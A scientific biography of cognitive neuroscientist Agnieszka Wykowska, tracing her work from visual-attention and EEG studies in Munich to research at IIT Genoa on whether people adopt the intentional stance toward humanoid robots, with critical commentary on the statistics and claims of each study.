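# Agnieszka Wykowska: a scientific biography, from LMU Munich to the Italian Institute of Technology

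## Philosophy in Kraków and doctoral work in Munich, 1996 to 2008

Agnieszka Wykowska is a cognitive neuroscientist who leads the research unit "Social Cognition in Human-Robot Interaction" at the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Genoa. She researches how people perceive and respond to humanoid robots, and uses those responses to study how the human brain deals with other people.

Agnieszka Wykowska was born in Kraków in 1977. She enrolled at the city's Jagiellonian University in 1996 and took an M.A. in philosophy in 2001. According to her doctoral dissertation, *Sources and time course of mechanisms biasing visual selection* (Wykowska, 2008), she then spent three years in an interdisciplinary cognitive science programme at the same university and moved to Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich in 2004 for a master's degree in Neuro-Cognitive Psychology. As a master's student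 she worked as an assistant in the department's electroencephalography (EEG) laboratory. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In 2005 she did an internship at Leiden University under the psychologist Bernhard Hommel, whose theory of perception and action became the main basis for the first half of her dissertation.

Wykowska finished her master's in 2006 and her doctorate in 2008; her Italian Institute of Technology profile gives the same dates. Anna Schubö supervised the doctorate and was first examiner, and Hermann Müller was second examiner. Wykowska submitted the thesis in March 2008 and defended it on 21 July.

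Wykowska said in an interview that studying philosophy of mind left her fascinated by mental states and how a brain could produce them, and that this led her to neuroscience. She remained interested in philosophy, and in 2007, halfway through her doctorate, she joined an interdisciplinary project on whether subjective time is a property of experience or a construct of cognition. She has also said that the old philosophical questions are still present in her work, citing the title of the European Research Council grant she won in 2016, "Intentional Stance for Social Attunement".

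The first two words of that title come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a chess program moves its queen out of a bishop's reach. A programmer could have predicted the move from the program's design, because it scores positions and gives low scores to those without a queen. Dennett called this the design stance. A person playing against the program is more likely to think that it *wants* to keep its queen and *believes* the bishop is a threat. This is the intentional stance, in which people predict and explain behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. It often works well and quickly, even when nobody has settled whether the machine really believes anything.

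### What the dissertation set out to test

The dissertation has no robots in it and nothing about reading other minds. It is about visual attention.

Wykowska introduces the problem with an example. You are collecting a stranger in a green jacket from the airport, and you also need a luggage trolley. A traveller in a bright red coat may catch your eye involuntarily because the coat contrasts with its surroundings. Psychologists call this bottom-up attention. Looking for green is top-down attention, which depends on what you are trying to do. Finding the trolley is slightly different. Trolleys vary in shape and colour, so you look for something you can push rather than for one particular appearance. Wykowska proposed that a planned action, and not only an instruction such as "find green", can influence what people see.

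This work drew on the Theory of Event Coding, which Hommel, Müsseler, Aschersleben and Prinz proposed in 2001. It holds that the brain codes the things a person sees and the actions a person plans in the same format, as sets of features, and binds features of both kinds together in temporary "event files". When one feature in a file becomes active, it primes the others. Planning to grasp a cup means deciding how wide to open the hand, so it should also make a person readier to process size. Hommel and his colleagues used the term "intentional weighting" for the way preparing an action gives extra weight to the perceptual dimensions that the action needs. "Intentional" here refers to the person's own intention to act and is unrelated to Dennett's intentional stance, which concerns attributing intentions to someone else.

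Fagioli, Hommel and Schubotz had already reported in 2007 that people preparing to grasp were better at noticing an item of the wrong size in a sequence, while people preparing to point were better at noticing one in the wrong place. Wykowska applied the idea to visual search, a laboratory task in which a person looks for a target among distracting items while the experimenter records speed and errors. A target that differs from the other items in one simple feature "pops out", and many researchers consider detecting it an early and largely effortless step in vision. If merely planning a hand movement can alter even that step, then action influences perception at an early stage.

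### Grasping, pointing and searching

Experiment 2.1 is the simplest of the three she ran on this question. Twelve paid volunteers began each trial by looking at a picture of a hand grasping or pointing, which told them which movement to prepare but not yet make. Next, 28 grey circles appeared on the screen for a tenth of a second. The target was a smaller circle in some blocks of trials and a lighter one in others, and the volunteers pressed one key if it was there and another if it was not. A light then came on under one of eight round items on a box below the screen, and the volunteers grasped or pointed at that item with their other hand. The search gave no clue to which item would light up, so the two tasks were logically unrelated.

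Wykowska expected that preparing to grasp would help people perceive size and that preparing to point would help them perceive brightness. The second pairing is weaker, because pointing at something requires knowing where it is, not how bright it is. To support it, Wykowska had to rely on earlier findings that people are good at locating things by luminance contrast.

These were the mean response times:

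| Searching for | Preparing to point | Preparing to grasp | Advantage of the matching movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 498 ms | 505 ms | 7 ms |
| Size | 580 ms | 567 ms | 13 ms |

The most important result in the table is that the effect of the movement reverses between the rows. If grasping were simply harder to prepare than pointing, it would have slowed both searches. The interaction between movement and target dimension, which tests for this reversal, was significant (F(1, 11) = 5.99, p < .05, partial eta squared = .353). The biggest difference in the table, about 70 ms between the two kinds of search, only reflects that small circles were harder to spot than light ones.

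Wykowska then tested each row separately with one-tailed t-tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and so have a lower threshold for significance. With 11 degrees of freedom, that threshold is 1.796. Both results exceeded it, with t(11) = 2.2 for brightness and t(11) = 1.8 for size, though size only barely did. One-tailed tests are defensible here because Wykowska had predicted the directions, but ordinary two-tailed tests would have given p-values of about .05 and .10 respectively.

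The twelve participants were 10 ms faster on average with a matching movement, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 19 ms, calculated from the F value. This is decent evidence that the effect is not zero, but its size remains very uncertain. The data are also not enough to establish that each half of the pattern holds separately. The means combine trials with and without a target, so they do not measure only how quickly people found something.

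Preparing a movement may not be enough to cause the effect. The volunteers saw a picture of a hand before every search, and *Imaging when acting* (2012), a later article on the same effect, reports that picture cues produce the bias but word cues do not.

In Experiment 2.2, Wykowska mixed size and brightness targets at random and asked eleven new volunteers to respond to anything that stood out. The movement they were preparing no longer made a detectable difference (p = .61 for the interaction). She also sorted the responses into five groups from fastest to slowest, in case the effect appeared only in the slow ones, but didn't find it there either. People did respond faster when the target dimension was the same as on the previous trial (529 ms against 554 ms), so one kind of weighting still occurred, but it had no connection with the planned movement.

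Her explanation is that these volunteers had no reason to favour size or brightness in advance and could wait for something to stand out. In the model she proposes, the search task sets a weight on each perceptual dimension, and the planned action can only adjust a weight the task has already set. The action works something like a multiplier, so it has no effect on a dimension whose weight is zero.

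Experiment 2.3 tested this. The displays were the same random mixture, but the volunteers had to look for one kind of target and reject the other, which forced them to favour a dimension again. With sixteen people in the analysis, the effect returned for brightness. Responses took 541 ms when people were preparing to point and 552 ms when they were preparing to grasp, a significant difference. For size, the times were 569 ms and 564 ms, a difference in the expected direction but not significant (p = .147). The experiment also rules out the possibility that the effect disappeared in Experiment 2.2 only because the display stayed on the screen until people responded, instead of vanishing after 100 ms, since the display in Experiment 2.3 stayed on as well.

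The trials with an item to reject gave a stranger result. People searching for brightness dismissed an odd-sized circle faster when they were preparing to grasp (542 ms against 556 ms). Wykowska takes this as further support, reasoning that preparing to grasp put more weight on size, which made it easier to classify the circle as irrelevant. She may be right, but extra weight on size could also have made the circle more distracting, so a slower response would have counted as support too.

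The claim that action weighting depends on task weighting requires the effect to differ between experiments, not just to appear in two and be absent in a third. When Wykowska compared all three directly, using only trials with a target, the overall test fell just short of significance (p = .06), but a planned comparison of Experiment 2.2 with the other two was significant (p < .05). The dependence is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the basic effect.

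### Timing attention with brain recordings

In the second half of her thesis, Wykowska left hand movements aside and turned to the older debate over whether a conspicuous object, such as a red coat, captures attention automatically. Theeuwes had argued that it does, and that a person's goals take over only afterwards. Folk and Remington held that it captures attention only if it shares a feature with whatever the person is looking for. The disagreement is partly about timing, over fractions of a second, and key presses come too late to settle it, so Wykowska used event-related potentials (ERPs). An ERP is the brain's average electrical response to an event, measured at the scalp, and it shows when the brain begins to process two conditions differently.

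In Experiment 3.1, sixteen people looked for a blue circle among blue rectangles. Sometimes a red rectangle also appeared, which they had to ignore. On most trials a small blue square, the probe, then flashed where one of the items had been. The brain should respond more strongly to the probe if attention is already at that spot. When the probe came 234 ms after the start of the search display, an early positive wave called the P1, 100 to 140 ms after the probe, averaged 1.4 microvolts at the target's old position and 0.02 at the position of an ordinary rectangle. When the probe came after 134 ms, there was no such difference. The red rectangle had no effect on the P1 at either delay, although people responded about 15 ms faster to early probes in its place. Wykowska concluded that goal-driven attention takes time to build up. Consistent with this, brain responses to search displays with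 a target and to those with only the red rectangle diverged at about 300 ms.

In Experiment 4.1, Wykowska found an earlier difference, 130 to 200 ms after the display. Another sixteen people searched for the odd colour in one half of the session and the odd shape in the other, so she could compare the brain's response to identical displays when the odd item was a target and when it was irrelevant. The difference was in a negative wave called the N1, which was slightly larger for targets (−1.1 microvolts against −0.8, p < .05). The probes showed that, at both 83 and 183 ms, attention also went to the irrelevant items, but less strongly than to the targets. This is awkward for both camps, because the irrelevant item did attract attention and the person's goals were already influencing how much.

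The first study found that the brain tells targets from distractors at 300 ms and the second found that it does so at 130 ms, but these results conflict less than they seem to. In the first study, Wykowska analysed the response to the search display only from 240 ms onwards, so she would have missed any earlier difference. An early difference would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a blue circle and a red rectangle are physically different. She suggests, explicitly as speculation, that there are two mechanisms. One weights the relevant dimension throughout a block of trials and shows up early. The other suppresses a particularly conspicuous distractor when needed and shows up after about 270 ms.

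Neither ERP study can show when a planned grasp takes effect, because the participants didn't grasp or point at anything. Wykowska and Schubö (2012), in *Action Intentions Modulate Allocation of Visual Attention*, later recorded EEG during the grasping-and-pointing task.

### The 2009 article

In 2009, the year after the defence, Wykowska, Schubö and Hommel published *How you move is what you see* in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Human Perception and Performance*. The article is almost certainly a version of the thesis's second chapter, which covers the grasping and pointing experiments. Its summary in *Intentional weighting*, a later overview of the theory, closely matches the chapter. In both, people prepared to grasp or point, searched for a circle that differed from the others in size or brightness, and only then moved. The results also match, except that the overview mistakenly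 has "shape" instead of "size".

The article should therefore not count as a second confirmation of what the thesis found. Its third author had also helped to write the theory under test and the earlier 2007 study. This is normal in psychology, but it makes results from unconnected laboratories more valuable. The broader claim, that planned arm movements bias perception, rests on much more evidence than Wykowska's twelve volunteers. *The influence of action on perception spans different effectors*, a 2023 review, calls the case for it compelling and cites her papers among more than a dozen. Her own later experiments again found the specific pairing of grasping with size and pointing with brightness. According to *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, the pairing appeared even when people saw a robot's hands.

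## From human attention to robots, 2008 to 2016

After her defence in July 2008, Wykowska stayed at LMU Munich for another eight years. Her exact job during the first five is unclear. Her Italian Institute of Technology profile lists her Habilitation for 2008 to 2013 but no post. According to an author note from 2014, the psychology department had employed her since 2006, but the note gives no job title for the early years. Her articles from 2012 onwards list her in the General and Experimental Psychology unit, where Hermann Müller, the second examiner of her doctorate, held the chair.

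Wykowska completed her Habilitation in 2013. This German qualification, earned through further research after the doctorate, traditionally qualifies a scholar for a professorship. Holders who teach at a university without a chair may use the title Privatdozent. Wykowska was Privatdozent and team leader at LMU until 2016. In November 2016 she was first examiner for a doctorate on her own earlier subject, with Müller again as second examiner (Carlson, 2016, *Linking Action and Perception*).

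In September 2013 she took a concurrent post as senior researcher and project leader at the Technical University of Munich (TU Munich). Her articles from 2014 and 2015 list her affiliation there as the Institute for Cognitive Systems, which the roboticist Gordon Cheng heads. Her early work there included a paper with Cheng on using EEG to help a robot sense a person's social signals.

### Working with roboticists before 2013

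Wykowska's first contact with robotics was through CoTeSys, an interdisciplinary research cluster that aimed to develop robots with cognitive capabilities. She took part in it from 2006 to 2010. She has said that she started collaborating with roboticists after finishing her doctorate.

By 2010 she was addressing roboticists directly. Wykowska and Schubö (2010) presented the link between action and perception at the International Conference on Social Robotics in *Selecting When Acting*, whose subtitle ends with "How Robotics Can Benefit from That". A year later she developed the argument more fully with two roboticists, Alexis Maldonado and Michael Beetz. In *How Humans Optimize Their Interaction with the Environment*, Wykowska, Maldonado and colleagues (2011) reasoned that before people can grasp or lift an object, they must pick out the features that matter for the movement. People have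 developed efficient ways of doing this, which the researchers thought engineers could borrow. The researchers also expected robots designed with human perception in mind to be safer and easier to work with.

The experiment behind this again combined visual search with grasping and pointing. This time the researchers also varied the setting of the movement, which differed along either one dimension or two, and found that it affected how quickly people completed the search. The result is about people, and applying it to robot design is still a proposal. A selection method that suits human eyes and hands may not suit a machine with different sensors. Testing this would require building a robot that uses the method and comparing it with an ordinary one.

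### How early a planned movement affects vision

Meanwhile, Wykowska returned to the question of how soon a planned grasp begins to influence what a person sees, which her dissertation had left open. In a 2012 ERP study, she and Schubö recorded EEG while people searched for a larger or lighter circle as they prepared to grasp or point at a paper cup. Eighteen people took part, and the researchers analyzed data from fourteen. On trials with a target, the matching movement again made participants slightly faster, by 6 ms for size and 8 ms for brightness.

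The two halves of the effect appeared at different times in the EEG. With lighter circles, the P1 wave (here 70 to 130 ms after the display) averaged 1.9 microvolts when people were preparing to point and 1.5 when they were preparing to grasp. With larger circles, the planned movement made no detectable difference to the P1, and the effect appeared only at 230 to 300 ms, in a wave called the N2pc. This wave is more negative on the side of the head opposite an object a person is attending to. The difference between the two sides was about 1.5 microvolts before grasping and 1.1 before pointing.

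So a planned movement can apparently alter visual processing within about a tenth of a second, at least for brightness. Wykowska and Schubö suggest that the size effect came later because larger circles were harder to find and needed more focused attention. This is plausible, but they had predicted an effect on the early waves, the N2pc, or both, and many different results would have fit that prediction.

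A control experiment tested whether the pictures of hands could produce the effect on their own. Fourteen people with usable data saw the same kind of pictures but never had to move, and the matching advantage disappeared. Word cues do not produce the bias even when people prepare a movement, so the effect seems to require both a picture and a planned movement. But both parts of that conclusion rest on not finding an effect, and an effect of a few milliseconds is easy to miss with small groups.

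### Robot hands in place of human hands

Wykowska also studied what happens when the hand in the picture belongs to a robot, working with Müller, Mamun Al-Amin and Ryad Chellali, a roboticist already at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa. Their conference paper on the topic appeared in 2012, before she joined TU Munich.

*Implications of Robot Actions for Human Perception* (Wykowska, Chellali and colleagues, 2014) used the same search task and paper cups. Twenty volunteers practised on one day and did the experiment on two others. In one experimental session a cartoon human hand showed them which movement to prepare, and in the other a robot hand did. The researchers excluded three people for making too many errors and one for being unusually slow, which left sixteen.

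People found larger circles in 370 ms when they were preparing to grasp and 376 ms when they were preparing to point. For lighter circles the times were 384 ms and 379 ms. This familiar reversal was significant (p = .008) and did not depend on whose hand was in the picture (p > .98).

Wykowska and colleagues concluded that people represent a humanoid robot's actions much as they represent a human's. They thought the method could also indirectly measure whether people accept a robot as a social partner, since people are unlikely to simulate the workings of a machine such as a printer in terms of their own movements.

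A p-value of .98 doesn't show that the two hands are equivalent. A rough calculation from the reported F value suggests that a study of this size could have missed a difference between them as large as the effect itself. Other researchers have found that people simulate robot hands somewhat less than human ones. The volunteers also saw only still pictures of the robot hand, which Wykowska and her colleagues acknowledge was shaped very much like a human hand, and then made the movement themselves. They may have had only their own grasp in mind during the search.

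### From a person's own intentions to the intentions of others

All of these experiments concern the participant's own intentions. In September 2012, eight days before the ERP study with Schubö came out, Wykowska published an article about intentions that participants attribute to someone else.

In joint attention, two agents attend to the same thing, often because one follows the other's gaze. Researchers usually study this by showing a face in the middle of a screen. The eyes move left or right, and then a letter appears on one side. People tend to identify the letter faster when it appears where the face is looking, even if the gaze doesn't predict where the letter will be. The size of that advantage measures how strongly attention follows the gaze.

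In *I See What You Mean*, Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012) asked whether the advantage depends on believing that there is a mind behind the eyes. You look where a person points because they may want to show you something, but you probably wouldn't look where a lever on a broken machine points. The study used photographs of a woman and of EDDIE, a robot head built at TU Munich. Eva Wiese and Wykowska contributed equally to the work.

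In the first experiment, 24 people saw both faces and knew them simply as a human and a robot. In the second, the researchers divided 48 new people into two groups. They told one group that a human was controlling the robot's eyes, and told the other that the woman was a mannequin. The pictures stayed the same throughout. These were the advantages for letters on the side the face looked at:

| What participants believed they were seeing | Woman's face | Robot's face |
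|---|---|---|
| A human and a robot | 14 ms | 5 ms |
| A human and a robot with human-controlled eyes | 14 ms | 15 ms |
| A mannequin and a robot | 4 ms | 4 ms |

The same robot face drew attention about three times as strongly when people thought a human was operating it, and the same woman's face lost most of its effect on attention when they thought it was a dummy. The effect of the instructions in the second experiment was significant (p < .003), and another experiment, in which people reported where the letter was instead of which letter it was, gave the same pattern. This is stronger evidence than the study of robot hands provides, because the effects are larger and the appearance of the faces cannot explain them, since the pictures did not change.

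Wiese and colleagues describe the result in Dennett's terms, saying that people follow a gaze more readily when they adopt the intentional stance towards whoever is gazing. They distinguish adopting this stance from working out what someone in particular wants. People have to treat a face as belonging to something that can have goals before they can wonder what those goals are.

This may not be quite Dennett's idea. Dennett's chess player can take the intentional stance while knowing that the opponent is a program, but Wiese and colleagues tie the stance much more closely to a belief that there is a mind. They suggest that people who say "my computer did not want to start" may be borrowing mental vocabulary without adopting the stance. Their experiments varied what participants believed about who controlled the eyes. The researchers inferred the stance from the instructions and did not measure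 it separately.

In both the grasping and gaze experiments, Wykowska asked whether a plan or a belief can affect an early and supposedly automatic stage of vision. She next ran the gaze task with EEG. In the second experiment of *Beliefs about the Minds of Others Influence How We Process Sensory Information* (Wykowska, Wiese and colleagues, 2014), 28 people saw only the robot's face. In one half of the session they read that a human was moving its eyes in real time, and in the other half that the movements followed a program. The researchers also told them that the gaze did not predict where the letter would appear.

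When participants believed a human was in control, the P1 was larger for letters at the gazed-at location than for letters elsewhere (1.48 against 1.27 microvolts). When they believed a program was in control, the difference was slightly reversed (1.41 against 1.53) and not significant on its own. The interaction between belief and letter location was significant (p = .008). Responses to letters at the gazed-at location were 3 ms faster in the human condition and 1 ms slower in the program condition. This effect of belief was in the same direction as in 2012 but less than half the size.

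Wykowska and colleagues built an "Intentional Stance Model" on these findings, in which attributing a mind to an agent controls how much the agent's gaze influences sensory processing. Their conclusion that gaze guided attention only when people believed a human was behind it is too strong. In their first experiment, which compared a human face with a robot face, the later N1 wave was larger at the gazed-at location for both faces. In 2012 the robot's gaze had also produced a small but reliable advantage when supposedly no human controlled it.

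### Telling a person from a program

In the gaze studies with instructions, the experimenters told participants who was in control. Outside the laboratory, people have to judge this from behaviour. Wykowska, with Cheng and colleagues in Singapore and Munich, tested whether people can do so using a version of the Turing test. In this test, a judge tries to tell a human from a machine by what it does.

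In *Humans are Well Tuned to Detecting Agents Among Non-agents* (2015), Wykowska, Kajopoulos and colleagues gave 24 participants in Singapore very little behaviour to judge. The participants faced a screen with a photograph of a human face and two small robot arms below it. On each trial, one arm rose and pointed left or right. In half of the blocks, a program started the movement after a fixed pause. In the others, an experimenter in another room started it by pressing a key as soon as a light came on, so the pause varied. The movement was identical in both cases, and nobody told the participants what to look for. After each block, they judged whether a human or a program had been in control.

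Participants were right 64% of the time, significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The second experiment, at TU Munich, used a small humanoid robot called NAO and eighteen new participants. The "human" blocks were recordings of human reaction times, and accuracy fell to 57%. That was still significantly above chance (p = .022), but only by seven percentage points, so "well tuned" somewhat overstates the result.

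The participants also may not have been detecting anything specifically human. The program's timing never varied, so they only had to notice irregularity. In the Munich experiment they were more likely to recognise a human block when its timing was more variable, and also when its pauses were longer, as if they expected a program to be quick. To show that people recognise human timing in particular, the researchers would have needed to compare it with equally irregular artificial timing. This may matter less to robot designers, who can use irregularity if a little of it is enough to make a robot seem more human. Wykowska and colleagues draw this practical lesson themselves.

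The participants also had to identify letters, as in the gaze studies, with the robot's pointing replacing the gaze. Wykowska expected them to follow the pointing more when they thought a human was behind it, but they did not. In Singapore they were 43 ms faster overall when the letter appeared where the arm pointed. The advantage was 37 ms in the human-controlled blocks and 49 ms in the programmed ones, which was not a significant difference. Sorting the blocks by what participants believed did not reveal the expected effect either. In Munich the pointing had no detectable influence.

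This is a problem for the Intentional Stance Model, though it may not refute it. Wykowska and her colleagues suggest that the human face on the screen in Singapore may have encouraged people to follow the arms regardless of who they thought was in control, and that gaze may be a stronger signal than pointing. Another possible explanation is that many people had no firm belief about who was in control while they were looking for the letters. In the earlier studies people read this information before they started, but here they had to work it out as they went along and were often wrong.

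### Luleå

In 2016 Wykowska became full professor of engineering psychology, the study of how people work with machines and technical systems, at Luleå University of Technology in northern Sweden. Her Italian Institute of Technology profile lists the appointment as beginning and ending that year. Afterwards she was an adjunct professor of the same subject at Luleå.

Two years later, she wrote about this stage of an academic career in *Beating the odds to secure a permanent contract*, a Nature Careers article in which six young faculty members gave advice. She compared research to surfing, because both take years of training and you can't choose the next wave. She wrote that young academics live like nomads, moving from country to country without knowing how often they will be in touch with friends and family, and that they eventually want to be able to plan more than two years ahead. She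 advised them to embrace the uncertainty, because stability comes with seniority.

She did not name any of her own posts in the piece, and for most of this period she had moved less than her description suggests. She had been based in Munich since 2004. The upheaval came at the end of the period, when she left two posts there for a chair in Sweden and then moved to Genoa.

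## The Genoa research unit and the InStance grant

Wykowska wrote the proposal for her European Research Council (ERC) grant in Munich, and while she was settling in at Luleå she learned that it had succeeded. The ERC awarded the grant in September 2016, according to IIT's *ERC grants to researchers Laura Cancedda and Agnieszka Wykowska* (2016). In *International Talks*, an undated essay for IIT's website, Wykowska recalls thinking that the project would need roboticists and AI experts nearby. She thought of IIT because iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot she had already used at TU Munich, was developed there. She talked to the institute's scientific director, Roberto Cingolani, who invited her to join, and she moved to Genoa that same year.

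There she founded the unit "Social Cognition in Human-Robot Interaction". By her own account, she established the research line, built the laboratory from scratch and recruited the team, which had 14 members when she wrote the essay. IIT's undated staff list, *People*, includes five postdoctoral researchers, seven doctoral students and Davide De Tommaso, a technologist who co-authored many of the unit's experiments.

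Access to iCub in Genoa let Wykowska seat participants opposite a robot that looked back at them. Most of her earlier participants had looked at pictures of faces or hands on a screen. Most of the engineers who had developed iCub worked at the same institute. Schellen, Pérez-Osorio and Wykowska (2018), in *Social Cognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, described one of the first experiments of this kind. People followed iCub's gaze much as they follow the gaze of a face on a screen, but how strongly they did so depended on whether the robot looked at the object they expected it to handle. The researchers took this as proof that a standard laboratory task could work with a physical robot.

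### The grant and the case for using robots

The InStance grant was an ERC Starting Grant, which helps early-career researchers build their own teams. IIT lists it as running from 2017 to 2022 with a budget of €1,499,937. The project studied whether and when people adopt the intentional stance towards robots, and how this affects social attunement. Social attunement is Wykowska's term for engaging the mechanisms that people use with one another, such as joint attention, or working out that something on your right is on the left of the person sitting opposite you.

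*Intentional stance for social attunement*, her final report in the EU research database CORDIS, lists four factors that the project tested. Two are the robot's subtle human-like behaviour, such as the timing of its movements, and its social signals, such as eye contact. The other two are the person's culture and familiarity with robots.

InStance's second purpose was to use robots to study human cognition. In a 2021 article, *Robots as mirrors of the human mind*, Wykowska argued that robots are controllable tools for this work, whether or not anyone wants to build better robots. A robot can repeat the same glance two hundred times with identical timing, unlike a human actor, and can respond to the person watching it, unlike a video. The experimenter can also change one feature of the robot's behaviour while holding the others constant. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments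 addressing human social cognition*, a 2024 paper from her group, makes a similar case for using robots in place of human partners, because so much research on social cognition relies on screens and short written stories.

A robot is a useful stand-in for a person only if people respond to it roughly as they would to a person. In Wykowska's 2012 gaze experiments, a robot's face shifted attention much less than a woman's face did, so results from robots may not carry over to people. InStance therefore had to establish how far people treat robots as social partners while relying on people to treat them that way.

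### The InStance Test

In the earlier gaze studies, Wykowska had inferred the intentional stance from what she told participants. The Genoa unit wanted to measure it directly. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) introduced a questionnaire for this, the InStance Test. Each of its 34 items shows three photographs of iCub doing something, such as grasping an object or looking at a person. Participants move a slider between a mechanical explanation, which might involve calibration, and a mental one, which might involve curiosity. Scores range from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

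Before using the sentences, the researchers asked 14 philosophy graduates to rate them without the pictures, from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mental sentences averaged 8.2. The supposedly mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale, and the researchers rewrote 15 of the 35 pairs they had at that point.

In the main study, 106 Italian speakers aged 18 to 72 took the test online. Their average score was 40.73, a moderate lean towards mechanical explanations. Marchesi and colleagues found that this average was significantly higher than 0 (t(105) = 28.80), which they took as clear evidence that people sometimes choose mental explanations. But this comparison is a very weak test, because nobody can score below 0 and even careless answers would push the average above it.

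Of the 89 people with no experience of robots, 27 had an average score above 50. Individual answers tended to fall towards the ends of the scale, so people were mostly choosing one kind of explanation. Average scores for the 34 items ranged from 10 to 78, and nine were above 50.

Eight of those nine items show iCub with one other person. The published item scores average about 50 for the 13 items with people in them and 35 for the other 21. Marchesi and colleagues nevertheless reported no difference between social and solitary scenes, based on a principal-components analysis, which groups items that people answer similarly and does not compare averages. The scenes differ in many other ways, so the people in them may not explain the gap. Still, a person's score clearly depends a lot on which scenes the test includes.

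The test is internally consistent (Cronbach's alpha = .83), and scores were not significantly related to age, gender or education. It has no human benchmark, because when the researchers tried a version with a person in iCub's place, participants found it very strange to explain human behaviour in mechanical terms. The figure of 40.73 is therefore mainly useful as a baseline for later experiments with the same robot. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) presented a revised test in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*.

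Two further studies, both listed on CORDIS, linked people's responses to robots to their brain activity. Bossi, Willemse and colleagues (2020) found that brain activity at rest predicted whether a person would tend to see a robot in mental or mechanical terms. Belkaid, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2021) found that eye contact with a robot altered people's brain activity and slowed their decisions.

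### A Turing test without words

Wykowska's 2015 experiments left open whether people recognise human timing or just notice irregularity. In 2022 Francesca Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska tested a program that varied its timing too.

IIT's *Human-like features in robot behaviour* describes an experiment in which two people took part at once, each with a robot as a partner. Coloured shapes appeared on a screen, and the person and the robot each had to press a button for their own colour or shape. Sometimes the person in the other pair controlled the robot's responses, and sometimes a program did. The researchers had measured the speed and accuracy of human responses beforehand and programmed the robot with slight variations on the average human profile. After 100 trials, participants judged whether a human or a program had been in control, based only on the timing of the button presses.

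Participants recognised when a human was in control more than half the time. They recognised when the program was in control 50% of the time, according to Wells's article for the news site Inverse, *A new robotic twist on the “Turing test” fools human subjects*. Wykowska told Wells that the robot had therefore passed this version of the test. Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* instead reports that people were wrong about the program more than half the time. Neither article gives a sample size.

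This small discrepancy matters because testing whether people could tell the program from a human requires comparing how often they answered "human" for each. Suppose, for illustration, that they recognised the human 60% of the time. If they were right about the program 50% of the time, they answered "human" for the other 50%, so they could distinguish the two slightly. If they were right about the program 40% of the time, they answered "human" 60% of the time for both, and their success at recognising humans came entirely from a habit of giving that answer. A score near 50% on the program alone therefore cannot show that people were unable to distinguish it from a person.

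The result suggests that a program can seem human just by varying its timing within a human range, which fits the doubts about the 2015 study. It provides little evidence about whether people attribute a mind to a robot, because participants knew their partner was a robot and had to guess who was operating it. Anyone who answered "human" was attributing a mind to the operator.

Wykowska told Wells that human-like timing may improve collaboration, but that a robot used purely as a tool in an operating room is safer when it is predictable.

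### What the project concluded

In her final report, Wykowska counted more than 80 experiments, more than 2,800 participants and 95 publications, three of them in *Science Robotics*. That is around 35 people per experiment. She drew four main conclusions:

- Human-like variation in timing, predictability and reactions to events make a robot's behaviour seem human.
- Eye contact with a robot affects social attunement, in both behaviour and brain activity.
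- Human-like behaviour and eye contact have similar effects in Asian and European samples.
- Long experience with robots makes people less likely to adopt the intentional stance towards them, while long experience of reasoning about other people's minds makes them more likely to.

These are the grantee's own conclusions, and the evidence for the last one comes from comparing professions, such as roboticists and psychotherapists. People choose their professions, so those who already think of machines in mechanical terms may be more likely to become roboticists. The 2019 questionnaire study found a difference in the same direction. People with some familiarity with robots averaged 36.7 and the rest averaged 41.5, but the difference was not significant and the first group had only 17 people.

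The report is also vague about the link between the intentional stance and social attunement, which gave the project its name. Wykowska had expected people who adopt the stance to attune to a robot more readily. But a 2023 project preprint by Marchesi, Kompatsiari and colleagues is titled *Adopting the intentional stance interferes with social attention when interacting with a social robot*, so the stance may affect attunement without always helping it.

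### Does a mental explanation mean belief in a mind?

A person can say that iCub "wanted" the ball without believing that iCub wants anything, so the InStance Test may measure how people like to talk about robots rather than what they think robots are. An earlier study by Sam Thellman, Annika Silvervarg and Tom Ziemke gives this worry some support. People explained the behaviour of a humanoid robot and of a human in similar mental terms, but were less confident in their answers about the robot.

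Marchesi and colleagues anticipated the objection and largely accepted it. They wrote that people may only treat robots *as if* they had mental states, and that adopting the intentional stance does not require the robot to have any. This reply works on Dennett's account, which treats the stance as a strategy for predicting behaviour.

It is less helpful for Wykowska's theory of attunement. She argues that people ignore a pointing machine because they do not *believe* it wants to show them something. If belief is what matters, a questionnaire that measures "as if" descriptions could miss it. The group has also differed over what counts as adopting the intentional stance. In 2012 Wiese and colleagues suggested that describing a computer in mental terms may not be enough. In 2019 Marchesi and colleagues gave asking a phone "why are you so stupid?" as an example of a possible switch to the stance.

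Wykowska also replies that InStance measured the stance through behaviour and brain activity rather than relying on self-reports. This helps only if those measures have some independent connection to belief. The resting-state finding doesn't provide one. The researchers used the questionnaire to decide who was inclined to adopt the stance, so the brain activity predicts people's answers but cannot show what they meant by them.

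Encouraging people to see intentions in a machine also raises an ethical worry, because it may mislead them. In her final report, Wykowska argues for encouraging it. She imagines an elderly woman whose robot reminds her to take her medication. If the woman adopts the intentional stance, she will take the reminder as a sign that the robot wants to help, and will find it harder to ignore than an alarm clock. Wykowska likewise expects children to stay engaged longer with an educational robot they see as intentional.

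But the robot does not want to help, and someone who takes a reminder as kindness may also trust the robot when its maker is trying to sell something. Wykowska does not discuss deception in the report. The "as if" argument offers a partial answer, since Dennett's chess player is not deceived about the program. In the medication example, though, the benefit seems to depend on the woman feeling that the robot means well. If she believes this less, she is less deceived, but she can probably also ignore the reminder more easily. Wykowska's remark about operating rooms suggests a more modest position, in which designers make robots human-like only where it serves a purpose.

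### Acting with robots and judging their decisions

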